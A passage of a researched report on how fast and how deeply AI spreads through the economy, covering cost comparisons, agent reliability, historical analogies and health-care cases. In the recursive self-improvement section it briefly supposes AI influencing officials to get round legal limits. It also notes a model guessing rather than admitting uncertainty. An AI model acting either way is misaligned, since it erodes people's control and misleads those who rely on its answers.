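Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with real tasks. A professional's work cost $361 on average, and GPT-5's was 474 times cheaper. But a professional took 109 minutes to review the result, which cost $86, and had to do the task anyway if the result wasn't acceptable. With these costs included, the saving was about 15%. GPT-4o's results were acceptable so rarely that trying it first cost more than not using AI. If 74% of results were acceptable, as the updated GDPval figure might suggest, the same formula would give about $180 per task, half the cost of a professional working alone.

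This still leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or a little under 2% of everything it produced. A marketing firm might tolerate that rate, but a hospital would need a much lower one.

### Phones, accounts and personal agents

A factory needed wiring before it could use electric motors, but an office worker can start using AI after a software update. Some open models can run on a consumer graphics card, without a data centre. In a review of its findings from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best of these models were a year or less behind the frontier.

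Personal agents take this further because they act through accounts people already have. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they became available in December to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta says people in the US and Canada set up more than 10 million accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

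Agents like these can bring AI into organisations that have never adopted it. A dentist with an old booking system will still get bookings, cancellations and complaints written by patients' agents. If surveyed, the dentist would truthfully say that the practice doesn't use AI, even though part of its daily business now goes through AI agents.

Computing power is unlikely to stop this spread, at least for simple agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The number of accounts, though, doesn't show how many people connect their bank to an agent or keep using it after the first week. Adoption through apps also works best for shopping, messages and paperwork. Nobody should be able to bring AI into a power station's control room by downloading an app.

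### Competition between firms and states

If AI lets one accountancy firm prepare a client's accounts in half the time, the firm can charge less, and its rivals must match its prices or lose clients. They may then adopt AI even if their partners distrust it. This is plausible, but there is little sign of it in the figures so far. Few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported any effect on sales per employee, and a firm whose costs haven't fallen can't put much pressure on other firms' prices. Managers may still adopt AI for fear of being left behind, but they could easily do no more than buy subscriptions.

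Competition is much stronger among the companies that sell AI. 80,000 Hours notes that they are spending billions of dollars to be the first to build AI that can compete with people on almost all valuable cognitive tasks. Cheaper models catch up within about a year, so a company can't rely on one good model for long. Epoch AI argues that AI companies have to keep improving their models or do better at something else, such as integrating them with other software. Either makes it easier for customers to use AI in more of their work.

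Rivalry between states has more mixed effects. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to fund AI, use it in its armed forces and avoid rules that might slow its own companies. It also has a reason to keep AI away from its rivals, which is why the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These controls slow the spread of AI in China to protect an American lead, though smugglers get around them. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. This is evidence of strong demand for the chips, but it is only weak evidence that Chinese hospitals or factories would come to rely on AI any sooner.

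### AI that installs itself

Integration work, such as connecting a language model to a hospital's records, has slowed the spread of many technologies. Tom Davidson and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who have written about the speed of AI takeoff, argue that sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work without human help. Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee would, with a login and access to the same documents. The company would have to redesign very little. If that is right, AI could spread slowly for years and then very quickly once models pass some threshold.

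Some evidence supports the technical part of this argument. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer as a person would, and took about 40 minutes per task. An agent that can use the screens made for people doesn't need a special connection to each program, which removes one of the more tedious parts of integration. AI can also build new products quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic made Cowork, a version of its coding agent for people who don't program, in less than two weeks by having the agent write most of the code.

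Installing software in a real organisation also takes unwritten knowledge, such as which of two patient lists is correct, or why the pharmacy ignores a certain field. New employees lack this knowledge too, but they usually know to ask someone. Current models are weakest at work that depends on it. In tests at Epoch, they did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when it had to find the context for itself.

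Many AI researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to have expected a long gap between AI becoming capable of work and being used for it. Sarma and colleagues report median estimates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which they read as also requiring economic deployment. That 69-year gap would be very strange if AI could install itself as easily as Aschenbrenner expects. But the survey is old, and Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. At most, the survey suggests that most of the field hadn't accepted the self-integration argument.

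### Where the money is

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy. Several heads of AI companies instead expect AI to matter most through research and development (R&D), by curing diseases or speeding up science. If the company heads are right, AI could transform the world while most workplaces stayed much as they are.

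Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is historical. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research. R&D therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment and other capital explains around half, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, so a company that wants to sell a replacement for labour will find most of its market in jobs outside R&D.

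They also think that ordinary jobs will be easier to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. The other eight involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

However, past growth may be a poor guide, because it happened when researchers were scarce and expensive. Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate the effects of R&D, but reply that extra research spending is only half as effective as extra labour even in a model that credits R&D with all productivity growth not explained by extra labour and capital. The order of events they predict also looks less certain than it did in 2025, because parts of research seem to be getting automated early, even if laboratory work is not. Stewart's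 examples of how AI is changing behaviour include OpenAI's sharply rising internal spending on AI coding and AI's growing role in mathematics papers.

In *GDPx*, however, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that get a high return from the best models, such as chip design, finance and software. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. In a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

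Both forecasts could come true at different times. Most of the companies with deeply embedded AI are technology firms, which fits the view of Kan and colleagues, while the total wage bill supports Erdil and Barnett about the longer run. An estate agent does not need the most capable model if last year's is nearly free. A few sectors might therefore use frontier AI intensively while the others run on cheaper models. AI use would still be very broad, although the money would be concentrated.

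### Physical work, trust and authority

These pressures make it likely that AI will reach nearly every kind of work done on a computer, but they are much weaker for work done by hand. On an early Artificial Analysis test of how well language models can understand, plan and act in the physical world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, and the leading models can already do most of the test's basic tasks. But a model that can plan how to turn a patient over in bed still needs a robot strong and gentle enough to do it. Someone has to build, deliver and repair each robot, so robots can't get cheaper the way software does. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by the end of the decade the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts. The same is probably true of nursing, farming and construction.

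Trust is a separate obstacle, because firms often don't know the error rate they need for the hand-over calculation. In the $50,000 example, the right choice depends on whether AI is wrong 2% of the time or 0.5%. Over 200 trial runs, that is about four mistakes versus one, a difference that chance could easily hide. Firms also can't rely on models to flag their likely mistakes. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer. A hospital that can't tell which error rate applies has good reason to keep a doctor checking the AI's work, even if the AI is in fact more accurate than the doctor.

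A low error rate also doesn't settle how much authority AI should have. A person who makes a costly mistake can explain it, lose a licence or go to court, and some organisations will want that accountability even where AI makes fewer mistakes. The calculation treats each task separately, so a firm might hand over a thousand tasks because each saves $24, and never count what it would cost to rehire and retrain the people who used to do them.

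## What could keep AI slow to spread, shallow or confined?

AI could be cheap and capable and still take decades to change how most people work. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which describes several limits on how fast AI can spread. These limits lie outside AI laboratories, so better models would do little to ease them.

Safety testing could slow the spread of AI. Where mistakes can hurt people, a developer has to show that a system is safe before many people rely on it, and complex models are hard to test because nobody can foresee every situation in which they will be used. The law often enforces this delay. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Accidents can lead to further rules. After the Flash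 Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

AI also learns slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which it could do freely because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improves the software further. But this loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

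Much of the knowledge AI would need is unwritten, and companies may be unwilling or legally unable to share sensitive data with AI developers. The learning may therefore have to happen again in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. Then people have to change their habits, and firms have to change their jobs, training and management. Some institutions hardly manage this. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising.

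The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes several of these limits. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital may hold months of meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Only 12% told the American Medical Association in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion, so the two surveys probably asked different doctors or counted different things. Using chatbots without the hospital's approval also does more to spread AI than to give it authority, because a doctor who pastes in a treatment plan still decides what to do with the answer.

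The group's reply about learning is stronger. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so slow learning may be a weakness of today's AI. But proving that a fast-learning system is safe may still take a long time. If a system never fails in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Simulations can supply some of those trials if they resemble the real world closely enough.

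### Factories built for steam

The standard example of slow reorganisation comes from Paul David, a Stanford economic historian who in 1990 compared computers with electric dynamos. Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882. Yet Faster, Please!'s *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, citing David, reports that at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

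Factory design explains much of the delay. According to the History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its production line from one huge engine. Its builders stacked the floors around the engine, and belts drove every machine at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts gained little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory in the order of the work. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy.

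Electricity did not show up clearly in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the marked acceleration of productivity in American manufacturing after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker.

Nearly two thirds of AI adopters in the Census Bureau's survey had changed nothing about the business to use it, much like the factory owner who installed an electric motor and kept the old belts. But a firm that works mainly on computers can change its procedures without constructing a new building, so it won't necessarily face the same delay.

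New firms can also skip the conversion. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that as computers spread between 1978 and 1998, American firms that already existed at the start lost 5.7 million jobs overall, while firms that entered in 1978 or later gained 43 million and ended the period with 42% of all payroll jobs. Some of that turnover would have happened without computers. Still, if AI follows the same route, much of the reorganisation will come from new firms growing up around it, which took two decades last time. There are early signs of this in studies the paper cites, which found 10% to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI helps most with starting one, though payrolls up to early 2026 show no matching change.

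### Costs first, gains later

Firms pay to reorganise years before they see a return, and official statistics record this spending badly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology also has to invest in intangibles, such as new processes and trained staff. National accounts count the staff time this takes as a cost but often miss the value of what the staff have built.

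Suppose a firm with 100 staff moves ten of them for a year to redesigning its work around AI. The other 90 produce 10% less than the full staff did, so the firm's measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the redesign is a valuable asset. A few years later all 100 are back at their usual work and produce 20% more than before. Statisticians count the whole rise as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

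Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting these intangibles for computer hardware and software puts the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated a gap of 11.3% for the end of 2004 and found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

The J-curve is a good reason not to read much into the lack of productivity gains from AI so far, but it can also be used to excuse a technology that never raises productivity, which would look the same in its early years. Whether firms are making the hidden investments is one way to tell the two apart. Few of the adopters in the Census survey had built new workflows or trained existing staff, so most firms seem not to have reached the dip yet. This suggests that AI's economic effects will spread slowly, but it doesn't show how large they will eventually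 be.

### AI, the PC and the internet

Whether AI is spreading slowly or quickly by historical standards depends on when we start counting. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product and compare the share of American workers who used each technology in their jobs.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Share of workers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
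| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 16% after about 2 years, 42% after about 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% after about 5 years, 45% after about 7 |

Counting from GPT-2, AI has spread at about the speed of the internet and much faster than the PC. But GPT-2 is an odd starting point, because few people outside AI research ever used it. Esposito and Zhang date AI's arrival in the mass market to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the computer's to the IBM PC of 1981. From those dates, AI took about three and a half years to reach 45% of workers, and computers took about 12 years to reach 46%.

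Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures measure how widely AI is used and ignore how much it is used, which is still only about 6% of American working hours. PCs were also expensive, so people who bought one had a reason to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC, but this is only a possibility without a comparable figure for hours spent on early PCs.

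AI as Normal Technology makes a stronger argument about the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users. It notes that the chart stops after two months, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, even though they were better and available.

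*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) draws on decades of sociology to describe adoption as a spread of information followed by learning. Early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until the technology is obviously useful. The article describes AI's adoption so far as entirely ordinary, even boring.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the comparison, arguing that AI is more like search, social media or the smartphone, which took years to take off where earlier technologies took decades. The AI Futures Project adds that time spent is a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is a fair point about authority, because an official could settle a trade policy with one question to a chatbot and the survey would record only a few minutes. But hours are the right measure of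 intensity, and they show that most workers have tried AI but few use it for much of their day.

### Getting it right every time

AI could also spread quickly but stay shallow, because people can't rely on it enough to let it act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably.

The gap shows up even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. From these results, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

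The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

These scores are better than they may look. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models do much better because many of their mistakes fall on the same few questions. But this also makes those mistakes harder to catch by asking again. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at a question instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. When the model is wrong, a firm that ran it several times and compared the answers would usually see the same wrong answer each time.

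The exam also doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. This was despite a selection process that favoured people, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three out of four people had solved. They didn't test whether any person could answer 16 in a row.

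People and models fail differently. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and counting objects, which people find easy, was among the models' weakest skills. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A person checking AI's work can therefore catch many of its mistakes at a glance, as long as they keep paying attention. This is a practical reason to keep people reviewing AI's work even when AI makes fewer mistakes than they do.

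Agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, have more ways to go wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a group that includes Narayanan, borrowed four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faults and changes in wording.
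- Predictability: whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how much harm its failures do.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and on customer service tasks such as handling refunds and cancellations. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately broke some of the tools. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research. The agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was worded differently. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking.

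Part of the flat trend comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. One of their measures scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. A model can therefore become far more useful and score worse. This is only one of the measures in the overall score, and a low value still matters to anyone planning to leave the agent unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

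Messy surroundings can also leave agents unable to do tasks they can do in clean conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on the same tasks with added hazards. The five strongest models' scores fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Most of the loss came from tasks that the agents could no longer do on any attempt, so better consistency alone would not have prevented it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. But it also means that some apparent unreliability is a lack of ability, and developers are good at improving ability.

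Other signs suggest that the gap can close. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the most accurate agent on one test of reproducing scientific results was also the most consistent. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the 16-answer test for 49.7% of families and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed it for 73.7%. Both models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the comparison is fair. Unreliability seriously limits delegated authority today, but planners shouldn't count on it lasting.

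### Acemoglu's multiplication

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known estimate of AI's effect on the economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* starts from the standard economic result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu estimated that share and that saving for the following ten years.

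| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 19.9% | 19.9% of tasks |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | × 23% | 4.6% of tasks |
| Average saving in labour costs on those tasks | × 27% | 1.2% of labour costs |
| Labour's share of total costs | × about 53.5% | 0.66% higher productivity |

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over a decade, which is tiny. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the 27% saving in labour costs he had assumed came from early experiments on tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

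Three of the four inputs now look too low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision that estimated the cost of systems companies would have to build specially for each use. AI has become far cheaper since then, though the cost of checking its work has fallen much less. The 19.9% is based on the 2023 exposure ratings, under which around half of all tasks are exposed if software built on top of the models is also counted. The 27% saving came from experiments with early chatbots. Recent models could halve the cost of some professional tasks, even including the cost of checking.

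In the second quarter of 2026, workers estimated that AI was already saving 2.2% of all working hours, nearly twice the 1.2% saving in labour costs that Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the workers' figure is self-reported, and few executives have seen any effect on sales per employee.

More generous inputs still don't produce explosive growth. If half of all tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating, and AI halves their labour costs, productivity rises by about 6.7% over the decade. That is ten times Acemoglu's figure, but only about 0.65% a year, roughly a third of the rate at which American output per hour grew between 1988 and 2022. The method counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster science. Acemoglu's small number is therefore best read as a forecast of the gains from shallow use.

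### Nuclear power and Concorde

Some technologies work well but stay confined. Nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, a smaller share than in the 1990s. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 flew for airlines.

Cost, law and public refusal all helped limit the spread of nuclear power and supersonic passenger flight. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to carry about 100 passengers. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic booms, and the ban closed off many of the most valuable routes.

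| Feature | Nuclear power | Supersonic airliners | Using AI | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | A few hundred power stations | A few airports | Phones and computers everywhere | A small number of huge data centres |
| Cost of starting | Billions of dollars | Very high | Little or nothing | Very high |
| Hazard people notice | Meltdowns and waste | Noise | Scattered mistakes | Little, so far |
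| Where the law can stop it | Each plant's licence | Each aircraft and route | Mainly in licensed work | Data centres and chips |

Using AI has almost none of the features that made nuclear power and Concorde easy to stop. A government can refuse to license a reactor, but it would struggle to stop an accountant from using a chatbot. Austria's voters could reject nuclear power for the whole country, but someone who decides individually not to use AI still deals with colleagues, companies and officials who do.

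Training frontier models is much more like building reactors, because it is expensive and happens in a few places. A visible disaster could therefore lead governments to restrict it, much as nuclear accidents turned many voters against reactors. That would hold back new models more than existing ones, since people have already downloaded many models and nobody can take those copies back.

AI may well stay confined in some fields, especially those where the law requires a licence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they judge to be safer than human drivers. They think such resistance can go too far. But Narayanan warns that if people simply let AI take over much of their work, the political backlash will be stronger than today's. A strong enough backlash could confine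 AI in more fields than AI's faults would justify.

### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The most serious challenge to this argument is that very capable AI might overcome these obstacles by itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years of 2025. The loop wouldn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI, because it would run inside AI companies, which adopt new models quickly and face little regulation. The resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

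In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives a reason why skill at AI research might spread to everything else. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything and are held back by their poor ability to learn on the job. But AI research has many measurable goals, so AI can improve at it quickly, and discoveries in the field tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images too. Patel therefore expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

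This would weaken some limits on the speed of adoption far more than others. A system that learned as well as a capable new employee could pick up tacit knowledge and help a firm redesign its work. It would still have to pass a long safety trial wherever the law required one, and a court or parliament would still have to change the law. If AI got round those limits by influencing the officials in charge, people would have begun to lose control of it, which would be a more serious problem than the speed of adoption.

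The evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, but with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

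Narayanan and Kapoor's position on this has shifted. In their original essay, they argued that the economic effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". In a footnote to their later guide, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, this exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

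Narayanan doesn't expect one soon, and argued in the same talk that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, Narayanan pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write almost all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same in other jobs, where AI will do any task that someone can specify and people will do the work between tasks. This would leave enough points of human oversight to keep AI under control, but "full" recursive self-improvement could remove them, so Narayanan suggests regulating that closed loop directly.

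In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, based on the same views. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also want to find out which bottlenecks society should remove. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the main delay, they would ask whether the trials could be faster.

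The best-known replies to this outlook mostly dispute something other than slow diffusion. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces written about AI and says it fits much of the evidence, including ordinary economic growth and low unemployment. But Thompson asks what would follow if it were wrong, and notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not improve themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI, which could still transform human life more than any earlier technology.

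The claim that AI will spread slowly still has serious defenders, and even some of their critics accept it for the next decade, provided AI doesn't start improving itself very rapidly. The claim that AI will stay shallow has serious defenders mainly when it concerns how much authority people will delegate to AI. For Narayanan and Kapoor, that claim is partly a recommendation, since they want people to keep control. Hardly anyone in this debate still argues that AI will stay confined to a few applications. The history of electric motors is good evidence of how long firms take to reorganise, but it can't show whether AI will learn to do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. If reviewers began to accept the papers, that would be far stronger evidence against a slow spread than another hundred million chatbot users.

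## How far has AI entered critical sectors?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly, most boldly for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on such work and predicts that AI will keep spreading slowly there. Health care, weather forecasting, banking, utilities, road transport and defence all involve this kind of work. These sectors differ a great deal in what they use AI for, who has to approve its output, and how well they could manage if someone switched it off.

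### Health care

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office. This software classifies patients or gives them risk scores. More than nine in ten of the hospitals using it predicted how inpatients' conditions would develop, but fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Its use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of these hospitals in a year. Hospitals that belonged to a larger group were more than twice as likely to use predictive AI as independent ones.

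Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell some medical software. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list by September 2026, none of which use generative AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most were listed after their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which is less demanding than showing that patients do better.

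The list is a poor guide to how much AI hospitals use, because it leaves out software for running a hospital, which the FDA doesn't regulate, and software that gives doctors recommendations, provided they can check the basis for them. A hospital can therefore use a language model to draft notes even though the FDA has never authorised one as a medical device. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. One idea was to assess them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with tests of competence followed by confirmation in the clinic.

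### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial provides unusually good evidence that AI can help in a high-stakes job. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to either this standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot possible cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

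The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers at screening, but it does not show whether fewer women are later diagnosed with a cancer that screening missed.

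A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist read it too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts the cut in radiologists' reading at 44%. A screening service that kept all its radiologists could switch the AI off and return to double reading the next day. If it had reduced its staff to match the lighter workload, the remaining radiologists would have about 79% more reading than they were used to.

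### Epic's sepsis tool

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis spread to hundreds of American hospitals, but several outside studies later found that it worked badly. The main flaw was in its training data. Karandeep Singh, who led one of the studies, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, so it was little help with the cases they missed.

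The antibiotic orders among the model's inputs made this worse. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data used to predict it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays by leaving out the tool's later predictions. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

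| Predictions counted | Accuracy score | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before anyone had begun to treat the patient, the tool did no better than guessing.

The original tool was a form of logistic regression, one of the simple techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with modern AI, though they treat its failure as a problem of complex models. It failed because of what Epic trained it to predict, a fault that simple models can also have. The case also counts against their claim that safety concerns slow adoption, since those concerns didn't stop hundreds of hospitals from adopting the tool.

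Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found accuracy scores between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. It still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The risk score needed to catch that many ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or be overwhelmed by alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

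The tool is easy to switch off, at least for now. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid patients arrived, because nurses said there were too many. The alerts only prompted staff to check a patient, and staff could still look for sepsis without them.

### Prescriptions in Utah

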